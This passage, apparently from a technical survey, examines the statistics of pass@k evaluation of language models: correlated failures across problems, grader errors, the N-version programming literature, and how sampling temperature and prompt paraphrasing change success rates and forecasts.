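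The higher values may partly reflect the settings. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which makes a model's word choices less random than in most pass@k work, and they note that their benchmark had few problems of medium difficulty. They also assume that runs on a given problem are independent, but they could check this only for effects tied to a run's label.

### One score with three margins of error

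Five runs on each of 99 problems make 495 results per model and prompt. Zhou and colleagues show that a binomial margin of error, which treats these results as 495 independent coin flips, is wrong for either of the two questions an evaluator is likely to ask. Let p be the success rate on a problem, B the variance of p between problems, and W the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single run on a fixed problem. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, B was 0.188 and W was 0.055.

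| What the interval describes | Variance of the average score | Width of the 95% interval for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 495 independent coin flips | (B + W)/495 | 8.6 points |
| Performance on new problems of the same kind | (B + W/5)/99 | 18.2 points |
| Performance on these 99 problems | W/495 | 4.1 points |

For new problems, most of the uncertainty comes from which 99 problems happened to be in the test. Running each problem five times divides W by five but leaves B unchanged. The pooled calculation divides both by five, so its interval is too narrow by a factor of 2.05 for the median model. This is close to the square root of the design effect, √(1 + 4 × 0.744) = 1.99.

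Repeating the evaluation on the fixed set of 99 problems would change only the outcomes of individual runs, so differences in difficulty between the problems add no uncertainty. The pooled calculation counts these differences as noise, which makes its interval too wide, by a factor of 1.96 for the median model.

With intervals that apply to new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. More runs on the same problems would hardly have helped, since even unlimited runs would make the median model's interval only 14% narrower than with one run per problem. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating runs is worthwhile only when a new verified problem is more than about 3.5 times as expensive as a model response, which it could easily be if someone has to write and check the problem.

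These results concern the mean success rate, and a high ρ predicts pass@k poorly at large k. Suppose a model always solves 60% of problems and never solves the rest. Then ρ is 1 and pass@1,000 is 0.6. If its success rate on the remaining problems is 0.01 instead of zero, ρ is still 0.98, but pass@1,000 is almost exactly 1. In the second case, five runs on one of the hard problems would still all fail 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues note that the two parameters of a beta distribution fitted to their data give a whole pass@k curve, but they checked its predictions only up to pass@3.

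Buran and Čadek also report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially for agents. Their basic model gives each agent one ability score and each task one difficulty score. Adding a term for overdispersion markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The extra variation could come from conditions that runs share, or from some agents being unusually good or bad at particular tasks, which a single ability score can't represent. In the second case, attempts by one agent at one task could still be independent.

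### Systematic errors on a single problem

A systematic error is a misconception that recurs across attempts. For example, a model might usually treat every year divisible by four as a leap year, and a programming problem might test 1900, which was not one. If the model makes this mistake in 99% of its attempts, its success rate p on the problem is at most 0.01. Those attempts all contain the same bug, but as the previous section explained, repeated wrong answers don't make attempts dependent. As long as each attempt has the same chance of containing the bug regardless of what happened in the others, the misconception only lowers p. If it affects every attempt, p is zero, and so is pass@k for every k.

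An observer who doesn't know p lowers their estimate of it after each failure, but p doesn't change. A misconception makes attempts at one problem dependent only if something turns it on or off for a whole batch, such as a prompt that includes a reminder about leap years in some batches but not others.

If a misconception affects 99% of a model's attempts at a problem, an evaluator will eventually get a correct answer by sampling more, and the usual formula gives the right pass@k. If it affects every attempt, only changing the model, prompt or method can help.

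### When related problems share an error

The leap-year mistake would lower the success rate on every problem that involves century years. A benchmark with ten such problems contains less information than its size suggests, because a model with the misconception will tend to fail all ten.

Suppose a benchmark has ten families of ten related problems, the model attempts each problem once, and the outcomes of two attempts within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 problems estimate the model's mean success rate on problems of this kind about as precisely as 27 unrelated problems would. Doubling every family to 20 problems raises the equivalent number only to 30, while adding ten new families of ten raises it to 54.

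Shared errors of this kind don't bias the average if the families are a fair sample, but they widen its margin of error. They especially affect large-k forecasts, because the exponent b depends on the hardest problems. If the model fails most of those because of one misconception, the estimate of b depends heavily on whether the benchmark happened to include that family of problems.

Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, found non-random correlations in a model's results across test prompts, partly because prompts had similar meanings and common failure points. Accounting for these correlations could change model rankings on major benchmarks. Llewellyn and Gray, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by numerical representations of their meaning and adjust for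 the dependence within each group. They report that this reduced mean absolute error by 4–73% on tests of resistance to attack. However, similarity of meaning is only a proxy for dependence, since two problems about quite different subjects can both depend on the same misunderstood fact.

When agents operate software, their successes also correlate across tasks within one app because those tasks share menus and navigation steps, as D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. To see the effect of ignoring a benchmark's structure, they simulated one with 15 apps, eight task templates per app, 27 configurations of each template and three runs per configuration. They based the success rates on real results from DigiWorld, their benchmark of phone apps. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of simulated experiments.

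| Sources of variation that the interval reflects | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and task templates | 95% |

These failures mainly reflect unequal difficulty. In the simulation, success rates had a standard deviation of 0.25 between templates in the same app but only 0.05 between configurations of the same template. D'Oro and colleagues treat the 15 apps as fixed, so even their best interval describes average performance on those apps, not how well an agent would do in a sixteenth app with unfamiliar menus, where shared navigation steps would matter most.

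### Faulty graders

A grader that misjudges every attempt in the same way has the same effect as a systematic error by the model. D'Oro and colleagues found an example in MobileWorld, an existing benchmark of 201 phone tasks. Eight shopping tasks failed in every run of every model with the same message about missing callback data, a signal that an app sends back. They concluded that the callback mechanism was broken and excluded the tasks. If they had kept them, pass@k could not have exceeded 0.96, however capable the model.

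Such a task has the same success counts as one that is too hard for every model. Reading the error messages or submitting a solution known to be correct can distinguish the two, but running more attempts cannot.

Pass@k also depends on whether a grader's mistakes are random or fixed. Suppose a model's true success rate is 0.01 on every problem. If the grader rejects half of all correct solutions at random, the recorded rate is 0.005 and pass@500 is 0.918. If it instead rejects every correct solution on half the problems and none on the others, the mean recorded rate is still 0.005, but pass@500 is 0.497.

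Wrongly accepted solutions push the estimate up, and the error grows with k because pass@k needs only one success. If a model can't solve a problem but 1% of its wrong programs pass the tests, the recorded pass@100 is 0.634 instead of zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LeetCode's hidden tests are not exhaustive and that they had no additional tests to estimate how often wrong programs passed. Bay and Yearick assume an accurate grader and treat grading errors as a separate limit that ρ does not capture.

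### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote on each output. If the versions failed independently, the chance of two failing on the same input would be the product of their failure rates, which is tiny for good programs. According to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

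The best-known test of the independence assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In their experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program.

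Six of the programs never failed, and the others succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and in a preliminary analysis about half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. The cosine fault caused joint failures on only eight tests, so programs that shared a mistake didn't always fail together. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment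 had helped to debug, and the faults they had analyzed appeared in programs from both universities.

Some advocates of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about their work. Later experiments gave similar results, according to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001).

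A theoretical explanation was already available. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, define the difficulty of an input x as the probability d(x) that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work independently, their programs both fail on that input with probability d(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

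The first term is the value under independence, and the second is the excess over it. Eckhardt and Lee prove that independently developed programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult, so keeping the teams apart isn't enough to make their programs fail independently.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with an invented example. Every program handles the same 99% of inputs correctly, and the rest are difficult to varying degrees. A random program fails with probability 0.0058. Two independently written programs both fail with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the 0.000034 that independence would give.

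This is the same calculation as for pass@k, with inputs in place of problems and programs in place of attempts. The variance of d corresponds to the variance in success rates between problems. For a fixed input, the programs fail independently, and the correlation between their failures appears only after averaging over inputs.

Redundancy still helped despite correlated failures. Littlewood and colleagues report that three-program voting systems built from the Knight and Leveson versions were, on average, ten times as reliable as single versions. But some of those systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

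### Deliberately different methods

If difficulty causes joint failures, one remedy is to use methods that tend to fail on different inputs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the Eckhardt and Lee model to teams that follow different development methods. They show that using different methods lowers the chance of joint failure and could in theory make it lower than under independence. If the two methods have difficulties d₁(x) and d₂(x), the excess over independence is the covariance of d₁ and d₂. Unlike the variance in the original model, this covariance can be negative, which happens when each method tends to do well where the other does badly.

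The same reasoning applies to repeated attempts by a language model. Suppose method 1 has a success rate of 0.02 on half the problems and zero on the other half, while method 2 has the reverse. Using method 1 for all 100 attempts gives an average pass@100 of 0.434, because it can't solve half the problems. With 50 attempts by each method, every problem gets 50 attempts at a success rate of 0.02, and pass@100 rises to 0.636. But if method 2 can't solve anything, the split wastes half the attempts and pass@100 is only 0.318.

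Real alternatives may share more weaknesses than their designers expect. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement in which nine different language models acted as judges and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, the nine judges count as only about two independent votes.

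## Sampling temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Evaluators can adjust it to change the model's success rates without changing the model or the prompt. Higher temperatures make attempts more varied but not more independent, because independently seeded attempts at any fixed temperature are already independent. Temperature changes each problem's success rate, which changes how widely success rates vary across problems.

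### From token probabilities to success rates

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a score called a logit. The software divides each logit by the temperature t before converting the scores to probabilities. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) gives the standard formula, in which a token with logit z has a probability proportional to e^(z/t).

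Dividing each logit by the temperature t is equivalent to raising each token's probability at t = 1 to the power 1/t and rescaling them to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at t = 1, they have 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at t = 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at t = 2. At t = 0, where the division is impossible, the software picks the token with the highest logit.

The effect of temperature on a whole attempt depends on which tokens a correct answer needs. Suppose a correct answer requires the second of these three tokens at one step, then the more likely of two tokens at each of 20 later steps. At t = 1, the two tokens at each later step have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

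| Temperature | Chance of the less likely token at the first step | Chance of the likelier token at all 20 later steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.782 | 0.153 |
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.122 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.334 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

Some randomness helps because the model's first choice is wrong at the start. Too much randomness makes it slip somewhere in the remaining steps.

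### Zero and above

At temperature zero, with every other source of randomness removed, all attempts at a problem are identical. The success rate on each problem is then either 0 or 1, so more attempts don't raise pass@k. A model that solves 30% of a benchmark has a pass@1 and a pass@10,000 of 0.3. Wu and colleagues therefore made one attempt per problem at temperature zero and 1,024 at every other temperature they tested. A failure at zero is also weak evidence about other temperatures. In the example above, the model always fails at zero but succeeds 15% of the time at 0.5.

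Servers can cause variation even at temperature zero, as a later section explains. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 11 models that graded essays repeatedly at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and only one was fully deterministic at zero. The temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance among repeated scores, depending on the model. Yet the average scores at the two temperatures differed by at most 9 points on a 1,000-point scale, so temperature can greatly change the spread of repeated results while hardly affecting their mean.

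At temperatures above zero, the software draws fresh random numbers for each attempt. Each token depends on the earlier tokens in the same attempt, but not on other attempts. The number of successes on one problem is therefore binomial, with whatever success rate the problem has at that temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, most attempts may be nearly identical, but the number of successes is still binomial because the attempts can repeat each other without being dependent.

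### The spread of success rates across problems

Low temperatures tend to push each problem's success rate toward 0 or 1, which makes problems differ more. The previous section's B (the variance of success rates between problems) and W (the average variance of an attempt at a fixed problem) add up to s(1 − s), where s is the mean success rate. A temperature change that doesn't change s can therefore only shift variance between B and W. With attempts grouped by problem, ρ is B/(B + W), so it rises when success rates move toward 0 or 1.

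*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a shift of this kind on CRUXEval, a benchmark about understanding what programs do. At a temperature of 0.2, most of the variance in score differences between pairs of models came from variation between questions, while at 0.8 most of it came from variation among repeated answers to the same question. The total variance was similar at both temperatures.

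*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) gives more detailed data for four models, with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, on three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench (programming), MATH-500 (mathematics) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what characters believe about each other's beliefs). The models typically made about 1,500 attempts at each problem at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. The table shows some of the results for Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench. The last column is calculated from the paper's values of pass@1 and pass@2, which together determine the variance of the success rates.

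| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@512 | ρ, with the problem as the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.178 | 0.266 | 0.373 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 0.186 | 0.380 | 0.660 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.177 | 0.457 | 0.833 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.164 | 0.475 | 0.879 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.466 | 0.891 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.052 | 0.273 | 0.659 | 0.27 |

Pass@1 is almost the same at temperatures of 0.1 and 0.6, but pass@512 is more than twice as high at 0.6. At 0.1, the model solves a few problems nearly every time and has very low success rates on most of the others. At 0.6, it solves the easy problems less reliably and the hard ones more often. These changes almost cancel in pass@1, but pass@512 rises because 512 attempts are enough to solve the easy problems at either temperature, while more of the hard ones are solved at 0.6.

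The figures cover 359 of the benchmark's 975 problems. Orly and colleagues left out any problem whose success rate stayed below 0.001 at every temperature, so pass@512 would be much lower on the whole benchmark. They also calculated pass@k from the success rates by assuming that attempts are independent, so the data do not test that assumption.

### The best temperature for one problem

For a single problem, the temperature that maximizes pass@k is the same for every k. Jeong (2026), in *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, credits this observation to Slocum and colleagues and gives a one-line proof. Pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which increases with the success rate p, so the temperature with the highest success rate also has the highest pass@k. In the example with 20 later steps, a temperature of 0.5 gives a higher pass@k than the other four in the table, whether for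 one attempt or a million.

Diversity helps on a given problem only if it makes correct answers more likely. A higher temperature that only makes the wrong answers more varied doesn't raise pass@k for any k. This contradicts the common explanation that diversity helps when there are many attempts.

Orly and colleagues found that for nearly every problem, the success rate either starts at 1 and falls as temperature rises, or starts at 0, climbs to a single peak and then falls. The evidence for this pattern is that few of the underlying measurements departed from it, and most of those departures were small enough to be due to chance. The smooth curves are not evidence for it, because the fitting method forced each one to have a single peak. The rates at temperature zero are inferred, since the lowest temperature they sampled was 0.075.

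The success rate peaks at different temperatures for different problems. Orly and colleagues measured the range of temperatures over which the success rate on a problem stays at least half as high as its peak. This range shrank as problems got harder, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of attempts a problem needs.

### Why the best temperature for a benchmark can change with k

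A benchmark's best temperature often rises with k. In Chen and colleagues' Codex paper, one model did best at a temperature of about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The best temperature for any single problem doesn't change with k, so the rise must come from averaging over problems that respond differently to temperature.

Jeong illustrates this with two equally large groups of problems. As the temperature t goes from 0 to 1, the success rate falls as 0.60 − 0.30t on the easy problems and rises as 0.25 + 0.15t on the hard ones. For k = 1, only the average success rate matters. It is 0.425 − 0.075t, so the best temperature is 0.

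For larger k, a small drop in the success rate on easy problems has little effect on pass@k. A small change in p changes pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 10 and t = 0, this multiplier is 0.0026 for the easy problems and 0.75 for the hard ones. Raising the temperature still lowers the easy group's success rate by twice as much as it raises the hard group's, but the same change in success rate now affects pass@10 almost 300 times as much on the hard problems. The best temperature for k = 10 is about 0.67, which raises the average pass@10 from 0.972 at t = 0 to 0.990. At t = 1 the average would be 0.983.

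The best temperature can also fall as the number of attempts grows. In Jeong's counterexample, a fifth of the problems have a success rate of 0.70 − 0.60t at temperature t, and the rest have 0.20 + 0.60t. Raising the temperature helps the larger group, so the best temperature for a single attempt is 1. The rates there are 0.10 and 0.80, so the problems that were easier at t = 0 are now the harder ones. With more attempts, a lower temperature is better because it raises the success rate on those problems.

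| k | Best temperature, first example | Best temperature, counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Limit as k grows | 0.78 | 0.42 |

In both cases, the limit is the temperature at which the two groups have equal success rates, because for very large k nearly all the remaining failures come from whichever group is harder.

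Jeong proves that the best temperature never falls as k grows if two conditions hold. First, at every temperature, raising the temperature further must have a proportionally better effect on problems with lower success rates. Second, the benchmark's pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies. Neither condition is guaranteed, and the paper contains no measurements of language models.

Orly and colleagues found that the best temperature often, but not always, rose with the number of attempts, k. Between k = 1 and k = 1,024 on LiveCodeBench, it rose from 0.3 to 1.0 for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 0.1 to 1.3 for Qwen3-8B. It stayed at 0.7 for Qwen3-0.6B and between 0.8 and 1.0 for GPT-OSS 20B. *CarBoN* (2025), which trained a system to choose temperatures, also found that the preferred temperature rose with the number of attempts and the difficulty of the problems.

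### Mixing temperatures

If the best temperature varies from problem to problem, spreading attempts over several temperatures might solve more problems. Wu and colleagues tested this with four small Qwen3 models on five benchmarks, using temperatures from 0 to 1.2. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt at any temperature succeeded. The share of problems solved was 7.3 percentage points higher than with 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.6.

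That comparison gives the mixture about 12 times as many attempts. To separate the effect of extra attempts from that of mixing temperatures, Wu and colleagues ran one of the models 13,312 times per problem at a single temperature on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems. After they excluded correct answers that rested on invalid reasoning, the model solved no more problems than with 1,024 attempts, whereas using several temperatures let it solve two more. This supports mixing temperatures, but only weakly, because the difference is two problems for one model.

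Wu and colleagues also argue that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures. In their main example, the model solved a problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. But if the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 attempts at 0.9 would still fail about 14% of the time. With many hard problems and a dozen temperatures, the set of solved problems would differ between temperatures by chance, even if temperature had no effect on success rates.

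Orly and colleagues compared the strategies more fairly by giving each the same number of attempts. They calculated the best division of k attempts among the temperatures and compared it with using one temperature for all k attempts. The best mixture beat any single temperature used for every value of k by about 10% at some values of k. Most of this advantage disappeared when they chose the best single temperature for each k. For Mistral 7B Instruct on LiveCodeBench, the best mixture's pass@k was at most 0.001 higher than the best single temperature's at every k they tabulated, up to 512. Dividing attempts equally among all 16 temperatures did worse, with a pass@512 of 0.833 compared with 0.891 at a temperature of 1.0, partly because it used some attempts at temperatures that were far too high.

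They give two reasons why mixing gains so little. First, a mixture makes fewer attempts at each temperature. In the previous section's example, each of two methods could solve only its own half of the problems, and splitting 100 attempts between them gave a pass@100 of 0.636. If the two methods are temperatures, and an intermediate temperature solves every problem at a rate of 0.015 instead of 0.02 or zero, using it for all 100 attempts gives 0.779. When success rates are low, splitting attempts is better only if the intermediate rate is less than about half the peak rate, and problems of similar difficulty usually overlap more than that.

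The other reason is that problems of very different difficulty are rarely sensitive to temperature at the same k. As the previous section explained, the outcome of k attempts is uncertain mainly for problems with success rates near 1/k. Temperature matters most for those problems, and one temperature can suit most of them. An evaluator can therefore choose a good temperature for a given k without knowing the exact mix of difficulty in the benchmark. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures using heavily distorted mixes, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% of pass@k on the original mix.

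### Consequences for forecasts

A pass@k forecast applies only to the temperature at which its attempts were sampled. Mistral's pass@1 was almost the same at a temperature of 0.1 (0.178) as at 0.6 (0.177), but a pass@512 forecast based on the attempts at 0.1 would be less than half the correct value for 0.6. No simple correction is available, because pass@512 rises with temperature up to about 1.0 and then falls.

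A pass@k curve that uses the best temperature at each k combines results from different settings, so no single set of attempts would produce it. For Mistral, the best pass@k is 0.186 at k = 1 (temperature 0.3), 0.475 at k = 16 (temperature 0.8) and 0.891 at k = 512 (temperature 1.0). A forecaster who extends this curve assumes that someone will keep adjusting the temperature as k grows. At a fixed temperature of 0.3, Mistral's pass@k at k = 512 is 0.660.

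Pooling runs from several temperatures obscures the effect of temperature on the success rate. Suppose a problem has a success rate of 0.01 at one temperature and 0.0001 at another, and an evaluator pools equal numbers of attempts from both. The pooled rate is about 0.005, which gives a forecast of 0.92 for pass@500. This forecast is right for a user who splits 500 attempts equally between the two temperatures, but the correct value is 0.993 for 500 attempts at the first temperature and 0.049 at the second. The variation in the pooled counts depends on whether attempts share a temperature by batch, draw a new one each time or follow fixed proportions, as with the prompt wordings discussed earlier. Recording the temperature with each result lets a forecaster fit each setting separately.

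The rule that one problem has one best temperature also depends on independence. Suppose a hidden condition puts each batch of attempts at one problem into one of two states with equal probability. If the success rates in the two states follow Jeong's formulas, 0.60 − 0.30t and 0.25 + 0.15t, the average pass@k is the same as for the two groups of problems, and the best temperature rises from 0 at k = 1 to 0.67 at k = 10. If an evaluator found such a change using many separate batches, it would suggest that attempts in a batch share something besides the problem.

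### Comparing correlations across studies

In the table for Mistral, ρ falls as temperature rises, with the model and the problems held fixed. Comparing different studies can suggest that repeated results become more consistent at higher temperatures, but the studies also differ in their tasks, models and prompts. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.744 on LeetCode problems at a temperature of 0.3. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models judge at a temperature of 0.7 whether answers to reasoning questions were correct. The median ρ was 0.80 with the benchmark's own prompt.

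Zhang and Martinez describe their repeated judgments as correlated, but they group the judgments by item, so their ρ reflects differences between items. Their statistical model treats judgments of the same item as independent given that item's acceptance rate.

The choice of benchmark alone can change ρ greatly. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents 64 times on each question. For GPT-4o with web search, ρ was 0.74 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts from several documents, but only 0.30 on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require tools. This difference is larger than the difference in Mistral's ρ between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.6. To measure the effect of temperature, an evaluator has to keep the model, problems and prompt the same and vary only the temperature.

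## Prompt wording and paraphrases

A model may succeed more often with one wording of a problem than with another. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (Ahn and Yin, 2025) separates two reasons why a model's answers vary. Running a prompt again produces new random draws from the same probabilities, whereas a paraphrase changes the probabilities. Wording is therefore a condition of the evaluation, like temperature. All attempts at a given problem with a given wording have the same success rate, q.

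Repeating one prompt gives no information about other wordings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model scored the same 20 responses twice. Its scores didn't change, so the reliability coefficient was 1.000, but a differently worded scoring instruction might have led to different scores.

### Average effects and effects on single problems

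The success rate for a particular problem and wording has three parts: the problem's average rate over all wordings, the wording's average effect over the benchmark, and a deviation specific to that pair. The average effect shows up in benchmark scores, but the deviations mostly cancel out. If a new wording moves the success rate on each of 500 problems up or down by 0.1 at random, the benchmark average will typically move by 0.1/√500, or less than half a percentage point.

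Pass@k at large k depends on each problem's success rate, especially for the hard problems. If changing the prompt's wording raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.02 on a tenth of the problems, pass@1 rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but pass@100 rises by 7.7 points. An evaluator who compared the two wordings by pass@1 would probably call them equivalent.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy across paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, but results on single questions were much less stable. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the majority result across paraphrases was correct exactly as often as the result for the original wording, yet the two disagreed on 23% of questions. Some of these disagreements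 were between a wrong answer and a non-answer, which are both failures. The models gave one deterministic answer per wording, which is a poor guide to the success rate at higher temperatures, as the previous section explained.

Repeated sampling gives a better measurement. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of each question. The added text cannot contain a hint, although adding it is not the same as paraphrasing. They made 20 attempts at each question without the extra text and 20 with it, two for each of ten random texts, and subtracted the average change that sampling noise alone would produce. Some of their results are below, in percentage points, for models without step-by-step reasoning on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

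| Model | Change in average accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average drop on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The sensitive questions differed from model to model, and the correlation between two models' changes averaged 0.00. An evaluator therefore can't use one list of sensitive questions for every model. Averaging over the ten texts probably hides some of the variation, since one text may help on a question where another hurts. Twenty attempts are also too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.001 from one of 0.02, so the results provide little information about the hardest problems.

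*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) separates the variance due to questions, prompts, models and repeated runs. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. Prompt wording and its interactions accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%. Wording could still matter a lot on single questions, because Messing's formula for the variance of the average divides the term for question-specific wording effects by the number of questions times the number of wordings, so even large effects of this kind add almost nothing to the total.

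*Measured or Real?* (2026) looks at single questions instead. It tested 15 models on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with 32 prompt configurations that differed in wording, the order of the answer options and the number of worked examples. For every model, the result under one configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65 as a measure of a question's difficulty for that model. At least a third of the variation between questions was therefore not due to stable difficulty. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised reliability to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

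### Splitting attempts among several wordings

Suppose an evaluator draws m wordings independently from a pool and makes k/m attempts with each. With a wording whose success rate is q, all k/m attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^(k/m). The average of this over the pool is E[(1 − q)^(k/m)]. Because the evaluator draws the m wordings independently, the chance that every attempt fails is this average raised to the power m, and so

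pass@k = 1 − (E[(1 − q)^(k/m)])^m.

With m = 1, the whole batch uses one wording. With m = k, every attempt gets its own draw, and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − s)^k, where s is the mean of q. In the earlier two-wording example, where q is 0.02 or 0 with equal probability, 100 attempts give these results:

| Random draws of wording (m) | Attempts per draw | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.434 |
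| 2 | 50 | 0.535 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.617 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.634 |

The first few extra draws bring most of the benefit. More draws never lower pass@k in this formula, because the chance that every attempt fails is a power mean of (1 − q)^k with exponent 1/m, and a power mean cannot rise when its exponent falls.

The number of wordings drawn, m, also limits pass@k. If a share z of the wordings in the pool makes success impossible, pass@k cannot exceed 1 − z^m, however many attempts the evaluator makes. In the example, z is 0.5, so the limit is 0.5 with one wording, 0.97 with five and 0.999 with ten.

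All of this holds for a fixed pool, and therefore a fixed mean rate. Replacing a good original wording with draws from a worse pool can lower pass@k. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove that varied prompts reduce failures if the chance of failure on a given problem differs substantially between prompts and each varied prompt, used alone on the whole benchmark, does almost as well as the standard one. Under these conditions, varied prompts leave no more problems permanently unsolved than the standard prompt, and the remaining failures disappear faster as k grows.

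### Experiments with equal numbers of attempts

Wang and colleagues also compared ten attempts using rephrased prompts with ten using the original prompt on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems from the Codex paper. Rephrasing raised pass@10 by a relative 13.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 8.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o-mini's pass@100 with an unvaried prompt was 0.909, so its gain in pass@10 was at most about 8 percentage points.

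Each figure is also the best result from three methods, in which the model rephrased the problem itself, another model rephrased it, or a pool of four models supplied the versions. Picking the best result afterward favors paraphrasing. In a separate test, translating the problems into Chinese and back raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@10 by 5.7%.

In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to each problem. Their "Variator" agent has a model write versions of a programming problem with a new story, terminology and variable names but the same input and output format, then makes one attempt at each version. The baseline agent makes every attempt at the original. They tested both agents on 60 competition-level problems from APPS, a public benchmark. To rule out memorized problems, they also created a "private" set by replacing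 each original with one of its rewrites.

| Model and problem set | Prompts | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, public | Repeated | 0.298 | 0.441 | 0.475 |
| | Varied | 0.265 | 0.446 | 0.480 |
| o3-mini, public | Repeated | 0.571 | 0.736 | 0.757 |
| | Varied | 0.553 | 0.745 | 0.766 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, private | Repeated | 0.262 | 0.408 | 0.427 |
| | Varied | 0.265 | 0.447 | 0.482 |
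| o3-mini, private | Repeated | 0.564 | 0.729 | 0.746 |
| | Varied | 0.553 | 0.746 | 0.766 |

On the public problems, rewriting the prompts lowered pass@1 by two or three points and raised pass@20 by less than one point. The gains were larger on the private set, though part of the difference comes from how Dalal and colleagues built and scored that set, as explained below.

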